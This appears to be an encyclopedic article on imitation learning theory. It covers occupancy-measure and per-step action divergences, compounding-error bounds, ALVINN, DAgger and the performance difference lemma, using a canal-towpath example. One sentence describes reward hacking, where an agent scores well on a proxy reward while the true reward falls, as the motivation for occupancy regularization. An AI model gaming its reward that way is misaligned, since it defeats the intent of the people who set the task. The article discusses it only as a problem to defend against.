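# Occupancy-measure divergence and per-step action divergence in sequential decisions

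## Two ways to measure how far one policy is from another

Occupancy-measure divergence and per-step action divergence are two ways to measure how much one policy differs from another. They apply to sequential decisions, where an agent acts many times in a row and each action affects its next situation. Per-step action divergence compares what two policies do in the same situation, and occupancy-measure divergence compares how much time they spend in each situation. Researchers use both in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of somebody who can already do it, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The two measures can differ greatly for the same pair of policies. If one policy takes a certain action slightly more often, it may reach situations that the other rarely does, so the occupancy-measure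 divergence is large even though the per-step divergence is small. Two policies may also choose completely different actions but spend their time in the same situations, in which case only the per-step divergence is large.

### States, actions and return

Suppose a cyclist is riding along a canal towpath. The *state* is everything about the bicycle that affects what happens next, here its position, its speed and the direction of its front wheel. The *action* is what the rider does, such as steering or braking. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number assigned to each state and action, such as 1 for every second on the path and 0 for every second off it. A system like this, in which the past affects the future only through the current state, is called a Markov decision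 process.

Rewards in the distant future usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.37, and one 500 steps ahead has a weight below 0.01. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), here 100, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) call this sum the effective planning horizon in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*.

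The *return* of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average. Many papers leave it as a plain sum. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, multiply the sum by 1−γ:

J(π) = (1−γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With that factor, rewards between 0 and 1 give a return between 0 and 1, and a rider who never leaves the towpath has a return of 1. From here on, "return" means this scaled version.

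### The occupancy measure

The *state occupancy measure* of a policy gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

μ(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The *state-action occupancy measure* μ(s, a) has the same form, but uses the probability of being in state s and taking action a there. The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1, so an occupancy measure is an ordinary probability distribution. If the ride ended with probability 1−γ after every step, or one time in a hundred, the occupancy of a state would be the probability that the ride ends there. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the occupancy measure more loosely as a policy's statistical "footprint". For tasks that last a fixed number of steps T, the setting for much of the early theory of imitation, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation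 Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, use a plain average of the state distributions over the T steps.

State-action occupancy captures both the states a policy visits and the policy itself, because μ(s, a) = μ(s) · π(a | s), and dividing by μ(s) recovers the action probabilities. *AutoQD* (2025) therefore treats the occupancy measure as a complete description of behavior, with one occupancy measure for each policy whose choices depend only on the current state. But as Zhu and colleagues note, the division only works where μ(s) is above zero. Two riders who act identically out of the water and never fall in have the same occupancy measure, even if they would behave quite differently in the water.

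The reason occupancy measures matter so much is that return is simply the average reward under them. The proof takes two lines. Write the expectation in the definition of return as a sum over states and actions, then change the order of summation:

J(π) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

  = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

A policy therefore affects its return only through its state-action occupancy μ. Two policies with the same μ earn the same return under every reward function of this kind.

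### Distances between distributions

Either kind of comparison needs a distance between two probability distributions P and Q. The literature mostly uses these:

- total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
- KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) )
- chi-squared divergence: χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

Total variation (TV) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q, which makes it the easiest of these measures to interpret.

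Papers differ on whether total variation (TV) includes the factor ½. Ke and colleagues include it, as does *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the name for the full sum of absolute differences, which runs from 0 to 2. This difference is easy to miss when taking a formula from one paper to another. Pinsker's inequality is TV ≤ √(KL/2) with the ½ and "full sum" ≤ √(2·KL) without it. Xu and colleagues halve the sum in their proofs but then apply the second form, so their bound on the loss from imitation is valid but twice as loose as necessary.

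The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, under P, of the log-ratio of P to Q, so the order of the arguments matters. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that happens under P, but it can stay finite if P gives zero probability to something that happens under Q. Ke and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that can represent only a single bell-shaped spread of steering angles has to cover both sides if it minimizes KL(demonstrator‖learner), so it drives into the obstacle. If it minimizes KL(learner‖demonstrator), it can settle on one side.

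Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative difference under the second distribution, Q. Dividing by Q(x) makes it very sensitive to outcomes that are rare under Q. It is the strictest of the three measures. Nishiyama and Sason list the inequality KL(P‖Q) ≤ log(1 + χ²(P‖Q)), so a small chi-squared divergence implies a small KL divergence and, through Pinsker's inequality, a small TV. This strictness is a drawback when P includes outcomes that Q does not. If an experienced rider never falls into the canal and a novice does so once in a million rides, the KL and chi-squared divergences of the novice's occupancy from the experienced rider's are both infinite, even though the falls barely change TV.

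### Per-step action divergence, and whose states count

Per-step action divergence takes one state at a time, measures the distance between two policies' action probabilities there, and averages the results over states:

Σₛ w(s) · D( π(·|s), π′(·|s) )

The weights w(s) have to come from somewhere, and the choice has practical consequences.

In behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning of the actions of a *demonstrator* from recorded states, the weights come from the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"). Xu and colleagues write the objective as the KL divergence from the demonstrator's action probabilities to those of the *learner*, the policy in training, averaged over the demonstrator's occupancy. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) uses the same objective but averages over the recorded states in place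 of the true distribution. Weighting by the demonstrator's occupancy is convenient because the calculation requires only the demonstrated trajectories, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show that the objective equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the learner gives to the recorded actions, so a program can minimize it without knowing the demonstrator's probabilities, by making the recorded actions as probable as possible.

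A penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the learner close to a *reference policy* (papers also say "base" or "safe" policy) while it maximizes a reward. In the formulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the KL divergence of the learner's actions from the reference policy's actions, averaged over the states that the learner visits, must stay below a limit. Training already generates these states, but the calculation also needs the reference policy's action probabilities in each one, which a recording of that policy's behavior cannot supply.

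The cloning average gives no weight to states that the demonstrator never visits, so a learner can match the demonstrator on every recorded state and still be unable to recover from a mistake the demonstrator never made. The penalty does cover such states, but Laidlaw and colleagues observe that a reference policy learned from human data may itself act strangely in states unlike those in the data. A learner gains nothing by staying close to the reference policy when it does.

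### A worked example with two states

Laidlaw and colleagues use a two-state process to show that policies with similar actions can have very different outcomes, and the towpath example has the same structure. In state 1, the rider is on the path and at each step either stays on it or leaves it. State 2 is the canal, which the rider can't leave. Every ride starts in state 1, and γ = 0.99. The demonstrator leaves the path with probability 0.001 per step and the learner with probability 0.01.

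In state 1, the two policies differ by 0.009 in both the probability of leaving and the probability of staying. The per-step TV is half the sum of these differences, which is also 0.009. State 2 offers no choice, so the per-step TV there is zero. The average per-step TV is 0.0082 over the demonstrator's states and 0.0045 over the learner's. By any of these figures, the learner imitates the demonstrator very well.

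For the occupancy of state 1, let p be the probability of leaving. The rider is still on the path at step t with probability (1−p)ᵗ, so

μ(1) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ (1−p)ᵗ = (1−γ) / (1 − γ(1−p))

The demonstrator spends 0.01/0.01099 = 0.910 of its discounted time on the path, and the learner spends 0.01/0.0199 = 0.503. Both spend the rest in state 2, so the difference is the same size in each state, and the TV between the state occupancies is 0.407. That is about 45 times the per-step figure in state 1.

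KL and chi-squared tell the same story on different scales. In the table, the learner's distribution comes first and the demonstrator's second.

| Comparison | TV | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in state 1 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| State occupancies | 0.407 | 0.552 | 2.02 |

Chi-squared is the most sensitive to the difference in actions because the demonstrator rarely leaves and the learner leaves ten times as often. Even so, its value for the actions is only 1/25 of its value for the occupancies.

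The multiplier arises because leaving the path is permanent. An additional 0.009 chance of leaving is small at any one step, but the rider faces it at every step and can never return. The size of the effect depends on the horizon. With γ = 0.9, where only about ten steps count, the TV between state occupancies is 0.074. It rises to 0.409 with γ = 0.999, then falls to 0.081 with γ = 0.9999, because over ten thousand steps both riders spend nearly all their time in the water, despite the demonstrator's greater care. A long horizon allows small per-step differences to accumulate, but it does not guarantee a large difference in occupancy.

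### Different actions, same places

Per-step divergence can also be large even when two policies visit the same states equally often. Suppose the path is empty and ringing the bell has no effect on where the bicycle goes. If the demonstrator never rings and the learner rings at every step, per-step TV is 1 in every state, its maximum, but the state occupancies are identical. KL divergence has no maximum. In their proofs, Laidlaw and colleagues use a two-state process whose permanent state has two actions, both leading straight back to that state. They make the KL divergence there as large as they like by making one of the actions rare enough under the reference policy.

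State-action occupancy does reflect the bell-ringing. When two policies have the same state occupancy, the TV between their state-action occupancies equals the average per-step TV, which is 1 here. Whether the measure should include ringing depends on the reward. If only staying on the path matters, ringing is harmless, and using a measure that counts it would forbid it for no reason. If people are asleep on the boats, the reward depends on the action as well as the state, and state-only occupancy would miss the harm. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest state-only occupancy when the reward depends only on the state, though they recommend trying both in practice.

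### What occupancy divergence guarantees about return

Since return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, a limit on how much two occupancy measures differ is also a limit on how much two returns can differ. Let μ and μ′ be the state-action occupancies of two policies, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) − J(π′) = Σₛ,ₐ ( μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a) ) R(s, a)

Both occupancies add up to 1, so the positive differences and the negative differences cancel in total, and each group adds up to TV(μ, μ′) in absolute value. The right-hand side is largest when the reward is 1 wherever μ is bigger and 0 everywhere else, and in that case it equals TV(μ, μ′). Exchanging the two policies gives the same limit in the other direction. Hence

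| J(π) − J(π′) | ≤ TV(μ, μ′)

The inequality holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a looser version, with the full sum of absolute differences (twice the TV) on the right, and also show that some reward function always produces a gap of at least half that sum. Together with the argument above, this means that TV is exactly the largest gap that such a reward function can produce. Xu and colleagues give an equivalent bound for unscaled returns, 2Rₘₐₓ/(1−γ) times TV, with rewards between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ.

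In the towpath example the state-action TV is 0.412, slightly above the state-only figure because the riders also act differently while on the path. A reward of 1 for every step on the path gives returns of 0.910 and 0.503, and the gap of 0.407 is just under the limit of 0.412. The gap reaches the limit if the reward is given only for the action of staying on the path, and it is zero if the reward is the same in the canal as on the path. Because the bound only limits how large the gap can be, a large occupancy divergence does not show that anything has gone wrong. The bound is useful when the true reward is unknown, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues propose it as protection against reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a stand-in reward while the true reward falls.

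Per-step action divergence gives a weaker guarantee of the same form. Xu and colleagues prove that the TV between state-action occupancies is at most 1/(1−γ) times the average per-step TV over the demonstrator's states. Their proof works for any two policies, so the average can also be taken over the learner's states. On the towpath the factor is 100, and the bound on the return gap is 0.82 using the demonstrator's states and 0.45 using the learner's, compared with a true worst case of 0.412. The factor allows for early errors that lead the learner into states where it keeps losing reward, and it grows with the length of the task.

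## Up to 2010: why small imitation errors grow with the length of the task

On the towpath, a difference of 0.009 in one action probability led to a difference of 0.407 in where the riders spend their time. Roboticists ran into this problem on a real road long before theorists worked out how large the difference can get.

### A network that learned to drive a van

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network received a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image, and its 45 main output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, because photographing enough real roads in enough conditions was impractical. On new artificial pictures, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the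 time. On the road, it drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second.

Pomerleau hoped to train later versions of the network on images recorded while a person drove, but he already saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, since the network also had to learn how to return to the center of the road after a mistake. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported that the network could learn from a human driver in under five minutes. A year later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he explained how he had dealt with the lack of recovery examples.

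A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no view of the road from a meter too far left and no example of steering back from there. Pomerleau's software shifted every camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, producing 14 extra images that showed the road as it would look from up to 1.75 meters off course. For each one, the software also corrected the driver's steering direction to allow for the displacement. The shifted images also added variety on long straight stretches, where the network might otherwise have learned to steer straight ahead regardless of the road. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on roads ranging from a dirt track to a two-lane highway. Pomerleau reports no run without the shifted images, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

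The method works because simple geometry gives the right steering correction for a van half a meter off center. Most tasks have no such formula, so somebody has to supply the right action for the unfamiliar states. In the DAgger algorithm of 2011, the demonstrator does this.

### Covariate shift

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program's training examples and the examples it receives in use come from the same distribution. This is often reasonable for sorting photographs, since mislabeling one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In driving, each action affects the next image. If a cloned driver steers slightly too far left, its next image shows the road from too far left. The training recordings contain few such images, so its next decision is less reliable and may take it further off course. The resulting difference between the states a learner trained on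 and the states it encounters when it acts is called *covariate shift*. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the process as a feedback loop and credits Pomerleau with first observing it, in 1989.

Training and test data can also differ for reasons unrelated to feedback. Pomerleau found that a network trained on gently curving artificial roads did badly on sharp bends, and training on more varied artificial roads would be an obvious remedy. The feedback loop is harder to detect because it starts only once the learner is in control. A test on held-out recordings will miss it, since those recordings also come from the demonstrator's driving. Such a test estimates the per-step action divergence averaged over the demonstrator's states, but it does not measure covariate shift, which is a difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's state occupancies.

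### Adding up the losses

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it in a simple form. The task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where a cost is something to keep low instead of high. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

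expected total cost of the learner ≤ expected total cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

To see where the square comes from, suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let the learner and demonstrator start in the same state and face the same random events. Until the learner makes its first error, both visit the same states, so the error rate measured on the demonstrator's states applies to the learner too. If that rate is ε at every step, the probability that the learner has made an error by step t is at most tε.

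After the first error, the learner may be in states that the demonstrator never visits, and ε gives no information about its behavior there. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner pays 1 at every remaining step while the demonstrator pays 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε, and over the whole task it is at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T+1)/2

This is only about half of T²ε. The full amount allows for error rates that vary from step to step, because ε fixes only their average. Earlier errors can spoil more steps, and an error at the first step can spoil all T. In the worst case, all the errors occur at the first step, where the error rate is then Tε, so the expected number of spoiled steps is up to T · Tε = T²ε.

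For a numerical example, take a rider who falls into the canal with probability 0.001 at every step and can't get out, while the demonstrator never falls in. The rider is still dry after t steps with probability 0.999ᵗ. Counting the step of the fall itself, the expected number of steps off course is

Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ), for t from 1 to T

The table compares this with a rider who makes errors at the same rate but loses only one step each time.

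| Length of task T | Steps lost if each error costs one step | Steps lost if errors are permanent | εT(T+1)/2 | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.05 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 50,005 | 100,000 |

Lengthening the ride from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the permanent losses by about 75, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Lengthening it again to 10,000 multiplies them by only 24, because the rider then spends most of the ride in the water. The quadratic growth therefore lasts only while Tε is well below 1. Once Tε reaches 1, the bound T²ε is at least T, which is already the most steps the rider can lose.

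### Tasks that reach the bound

Ross and colleagues cite two tasks that come near the bound. In an example from Ross and Bagnell, the learner's total cost is (1 − εT) times the demonstrator's, plus T²ε. A fork at the start of a path produces this formula. With probability εT the learner takes the wrong branch and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and otherwise it does exactly what the demonstrator does. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner takes the wrong branch in one run in ten and incurs a cost of 100, which contributes an average of 10 per run, equal to T²ε. Yet the learner agrees with the demonstrator on 99.9% of the demonstrator's steps, because they differ only at the fork.

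The other example is from Kääriäinen, who in 2006 studied programs that predict a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. During training the previous item is always correct. During use it is the program's own last prediction, which may be wrong. An error rate of ε in training can then lead to an expected

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

mistakes over T items. The formula describes a program that one slip puts out of step and only another slip puts right. With ε = 0.001 it gives 4.7 mistakes for T = 100 and 284 for T = 1,000, not far below the figures for permanent errors. So quadratic growth does not require a canal. It also occurs when a return is possible but the learner has no tendency to make one.

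### From different actions to different occupancies

These results concern tasks of fixed length. The discounted version puts a limit on the difference between state occupancies in terms of the difference between actions. Let μ be the learner's state occupancy, μ′ the demonstrator's, and δ the per-step TV averaged over the demonstrator's states. Xu and colleagues prove that

TV(μ, μ′) ≤ γ/(1−γ) · δ

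They do it by inverting a matrix, but there is a shorter route. A policy can be in a state either because it started there or because it has just arrived from another state, so every state occupancy satisfies

μ(s′) = (1−γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σₛ μ(s) P(s′ | s)

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and P(s′ | s) is the probability that the policy moves from s to s′ in one step. Write Pμ for the sum on the right, which is the distribution one step later. The demonstrator's occupancy satisfies the same equation with its own transition probabilities P′. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the starting states, and the rest can be arranged as

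μ − μ′ = γ P(μ − μ′) + γ (P − P′) μ′

The term γP(μ − μ′) carries the existing difference forward by one step. If two distributions go through the same transition, the TV between them can't increase, so this term contributes at most γ · TV(μ, μ′). The other term is the new difference that arises when the learner and the demonstrator each take one step from the demonstrator's states. Where they end up can't differ by more than their actions do, so it contributes at most γδ. Together,

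TV(μ, μ′) ≤ γ · TV(μ, μ′) + γδ

and moving the first term to the left gives the result. Exchanging the two policies gives the same inequality with δ averaged over the learner's states.

For the two riders with γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99. The limit is 0.81 using the demonstrator's states and 0.45 using the learner's, while the true value is 0.407.

The limits are too high because the proof lets a difference last forever, reduced only by discounting. A rider in the canal and a rider on the path stop differing once the second rider also falls in. In the version that averages over the demonstrator's states, the learner's transitions carry the difference forward. The learner leaves the path with probability 0.01, so the difference shrinks by 1% per step, which lowers the factor from 99 to about 50. In the version that averages over the learner's states, the demonstrator's transitions carry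 the difference forward, so it shrinks by only 0.1% per step and the factor is about 90. With these corrections, both versions give exactly 0.407. If the demonstrator never left the path, the version that averages over the learner's states would need no correction.

### The effect on reward

For state-action occupancy, adding δ for the difference in the current action gives the previous section's factor of 1/(1−γ), and hence a limit of δ/(1−γ) on the gap in return. The square reappears if the discounted rewards are left as a plain sum, without the factor 1−γ:

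gap in total discounted reward ≤ δ/(1−γ)²

The two forms are related in the same way as a total loss of T²ε and an average loss per step of Tε. In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) present the squared bound as extending the results of Ross and colleagues and of Syed and Schapire to endless tasks. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010) analyzed cloning in tasks of fixed length.

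A fork also attains the discounted bound. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to a state where it stays forever and receives a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a state where it stays forever and receives −1 per step. The demonstrator takes the better action with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the fork accounts for 1% of discounted time, so the average per-step TV is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The TV between the state occupancies is 0.0495, exactly 99 times as large. The learner's total discounted reward is 9.9 lower than the demonstrator's. The bound on this difference is 10, which includes a doubling because rewards run from −1 to 1.

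Behavioral cloning usually minimizes KL divergence instead of TV, which weakens the guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL divergence of κ limits the average per-step TV to √(κ/2), so the bound on the return gap falls only with the square root of the training objective. The 2019 paper notes that this agrees with Syed and Schapire. On the towpath, the average KL divergence of the learner's actions from the demonstrator's, in the direction that cloning uses, is 0.0061. The per-step TV is therefore at most 0.055, about seven times the true figure. Multiplying by 100 gives a limit of 5.5 on a return gap that can't exceed 1, so a training loss that looks small may guarantee nothing about the return.

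The fork does not show that Xu and colleagues' KL bound is tight, although they offer it as evidence of this. It attains the bound when TV measures the difference in actions, but the square root in the KL version makes that bound loose here. For γ = 0.99, the KL bound allows a gap of 295, while the actual gap is 9.9, and the ratio grows as γ approaches 1.

### What the bounds assume

Both derivations allow the worst possible consequences after the learner departs from the demonstrator's behavior. This can happen because the environment offers no way back, as with the canal, or because the learner never learned to take a way back that exists, as with a van drifting across an ordinary road. The bounds treat these cases alike. Pomerleau's shifted images help only with the drifting van, because the canal has no exit that a rider could learn to take.

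Losses are much smaller when recovery is possible and the learner has learned how to recover. A rider who makes an error once in a thousand steps and is always back on course within five steps loses about 5 steps in 1,000, compared with 368 if errors are permanent.

ALVINN's first test shows how far the bound can be from practice. If a choice more than two units from the correct direction counts as an error, the network's error rate on artificial images was about 0.1. For only 100 images, T²ε is then 1,000, ten times the largest possible loss. The van nevertheless followed its 400-meter path. A slightly wrong steering angle moves a slow van only a short distance before the next image arrives, and Pomerleau had included views from many positions on the road in the training set. The error rate also counts a choice three units off the same as full lock in the wrong direction. This is a single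 comparison between artificial images and a real path, but it is a good reason not to treat T²ε as a forecast.

The bounds also take ε to be the true error rate on the demonstrator's states, which is usually higher than the error rate on the training recordings. Xu and colleagues bound this true error rate for a demonstrator and a learner that each take one fixed action per state. If the learner chooses among N policies, including the demonstrator's, and matches all m recorded state-action pairs, then with probability at least 1−p its true error rate is at most (log N + log(1/p))/m. The bound on total reward multiplies this rate by the square of the effective horizon, so keeping the same guarantee when the horizon doubles requires four times as many recorded pairs. Later work, mostly since 2020, examines how much of this growth is unavoidable.

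Experiments agree with the direction of the theory but don't establish that error grows with the square of the task length. In their 2019 paper, Xu, Li and Yu trained simulated walking and hopping robots on 25 demonstrations each and varied the discount factor. As the effective horizon grew, the gap between the cloned policy and the demonstrator widened faster than it did for the other imitation methods, most clearly for the one-legged Hopper. Part of this widening is automatic, because a learner that loses the same fraction of reward at every step loses more in total over a longer horizon. In later experiments, Xu and colleagues found that cloning became competitive once it had plenty of demonstrations, which is consistent with the theory because a small enough per-step error adds up to little even over a long task.

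## 2011: DAgger and labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") for tasks where no formula like Pomerleau's supplies the right corrections. The learner performs the task, the demonstrator gives the right action for every state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions, as in behavioral cloning.
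2. The current policy performs the task. The demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action the demonstrator would have taken there.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best in a validation test is the result.

The labels in step 2 don't affect the ride in progress. If the learner is heading for the canal, the demonstrator can record a sharp turn away from it, but the learner still controls the steering. Bagnell (2015) explains in *An Invitation to Imitation* that the old labels stay in the collection so that the learner doesn't forget situations it has already mastered.

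### The same loss on different states

DAgger compares the learner's action with the demonstrator's in the same way as behavioral cloning. It differs only in the states over which it averages this comparison, which come from the learner's trajectories as well as the demonstrator's.

A variant of the towpath shows how much this can matter. Suppose the rider is either in the middle of the path or on the grass beside it, and every step on the grass costs 1. The demonstrator never drifts onto the grass but would steer back at once if it did. A cloned rider drifts off with probability 0.01 per step and, having seen no examples of grass, steers back with a probability of only 0.05. A second rider drifts just as often, but it has trained on labeled grass states and steers back with probability 0.95. In the long run:

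| Rider | Error rate on the demonstrator's states | Error rate on the rider's own states | Share of time on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Trained on grass states too | 1% | 1.04% | 1.04% |

Only the error rate on a rider's own states distinguishes the two. Here that rate equals the share of time the rider spends on the grass, because every wrong action puts or keeps the rider there and every right one leads back to the middle.

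Minimizing this error rate directly is hard because the learner's states depend on its policy. Every change to the policy also changes the data used to judge it. Ross and colleagues point out that the learner can sample these states only by acting, and that the problem is not convex even when the loss is, so an optimizer may settle on a poor solution. DAgger instead solves a series of ordinary supervised learning problems.

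Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods that train on the learner's own states. Forward training trains a separate policy for each time step on the states that the earlier policies reach, which is impractical for a task of 1,000 steps. SMILe trains one new policy per round and adds it to a random mixture that gradually replaces the demonstrator, but the mixture keeps its weaker policies and may pick one at any step.

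DAgger can also let the demonstrator share control during data collection. At every step of round i, the demonstrator's action is executed with probability βᵢ and the learner's with probability 1−βᵢ. This is useful early on, when a poor learner would spend most of its time in states that a better one will never reach. βᵢ can shrink over time, for example by half each round, and the theory requires only that its average tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the simplest version, the demonstrator has full control in the first round and none afterwards.

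### The performance difference lemma

The guarantee for DAgger rests on an identity called the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used to work out how far a policy can be from the best one. For a task of T steps, let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the demonstrator act for the remaining steps. The lemma is

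extra cost of the learner = Σₜ E[ Q(sₜ, learner's action) − Q(sₜ, demonstrator's action) ]

where the states sₜ are the ones that the learner visits.

Ross and colleagues prove it by comparing rides in which the learner hands over to the demonstrator at different steps. In ride k, the learner steers for the first k steps and the demonstrator steers for the rest, so the demonstrator steers all of ride 0 and the learner steers all of ride T. Rides k−1 and k are identical until step k, when both are in a state that the learner has reached. Ride k−1 then takes the demonstrator's action and ride k takes the learner's, and the demonstrator steers both from there on. The difference in their expected costs is therefore the term for step k in the sum. Adding up these differences from k = 1 to T cancels the expected costs of every ride except the first and the last.

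A term is zero whenever the learner takes the demonstrator's action. Let u be the most that a single different action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, and let ε be the probability of a different action, averaged over the *learner's* states. Then

expected total cost of the learner ≤ expected total cost of the demonstrator + uTε

The lemma holds for any two policies, so the learner and demonstrator can exchange roles in it. Errors are then measured in the demonstrator's states, and the cost of each one depends on what happens if the learner carries on afterwards. In the worst case, an error incurs cost at every remaining step, which leads to cloning's T²ε bound. DAgger's guarantee comes from the same identity, but it measures errors in the learner's states and can assume that the demonstrator would handle the recovery.

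For discounted rewards and the scaled return, the lemma becomes

J(π) − J(π′) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) A(s, a)

Here μ is the occupancy measure of π. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the gain in total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following π′, instead of following π′ from the start. Kakade and Langford scale the advantage by 1−γ as well, which puts a factor of 1/(1−γ) in front of the sum. Sun's (2021) *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* gives a short proof. The gap between the two policies from a given state equals the average advantage of π's first action plus γ times the gap from the next state, and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

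The original towpath, with the canal, provides a check. With γ = 0.99, leaving the path once reduces the demonstrator's discounted future reward by 90.08. The learner's probability of leaving is 0.009 higher than the demonstrator's, and the learner spends 0.5025 of its discounted time on the path. The product is 0.009 × 90.08 × 0.5025 = 0.407, which matches the gap in return found earlier.

### How retraining makes the error small where it counts

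The bound is useful only if ε is small on the learner's own states. But DAgger never trains a policy on the states that policy will visit, because the policy has to act to generate them. The proof addresses this with *online learning*, the theory of programs that must make each prediction before they receive the data that will test it.

In each round the learner commits to a policy, and the test is how often that policy disagrees with the demonstrator on the states it then visits. The *regret* after N rounds is the average error in these tests minus the average error that the best single policy, picked with hindsight, would have had on the same states. A learning method has *no regret* if this difference shrinks to zero as N grows. Writing ε_N for the error of the best policy in hindsight and γ_N for the regret (unrelated to the discount factor),

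average over rounds of each policy's error on its own states ≤ ε_N + γ_N

At least one policy must do as well as the average, so it has the small ε that the bound requires. For example, if some fixed policy could match the demonstrator on 99% of all the states collected, and the regret has fallen to 0.005, then at least one of the policies disagrees with the demonstrator on at most 1.5% of the states it visits.

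Retraining on the whole collection has this property when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. After 50 rounds, another round adds only about 2% to the data, so the retrained policy is almost the same as the one that visited the new states. The regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, and Bagnell says that formal results exist only for simpler learners such as linear predictors. DAgger has often worked well outside these conditions, though.

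The guarantee doesn't identify which policy is good. Ross and colleagues choose one by validation or at random, while Bagnell finds that the last policy is usually good enough. The theory also requires many rounds. The number grows in proportion to uT, up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited data in each round, and the proof for a few trajectories per round requires on the order of u²T² rounds. The original experiments used 20.

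The ε in DAgger's bound also differs from the ε in cloning's, because one policy now has to fit both the demonstrator's clean rides and all the unusual situations from early rounds. A simple learner may not be able to do this. According to Bagnell, either the supervised problem becomes too hard or one of the policies imitates well over the whole task. Even so, with T = 1,000 and u = 5, DAgger's ε can be up to 200 times cloning's before its bound becomes worse.

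Shared control complicates the proof because the states then come from a mixture of the learner and the demonstrator. If the demonstrator acts at each step with probability β, it takes at least one of the T actions with probability at most Tβ. The total variation distance between the mixture's states and those of the learner alone is therefore also at most Tβ. This bound is informative only when β is below 1/T, since total variation never exceeds 1. In a 1,000-step episode, if β starts at 1, it falls below 1/T in round 11 when it halves every round and in round 67 when it shrinks by 10% per round.

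### When one wrong action costs the rest of the task

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call u the recoverability parameter and define it as the largest loss that a single action can cause in any state if the demonstrator then takes over. Ross and colleagues need the limit only for states the learner can reach. In both versions, u depends on the demonstrator as well as the task, because a demonstrator who has never had to get off the grass may be slow to do so.

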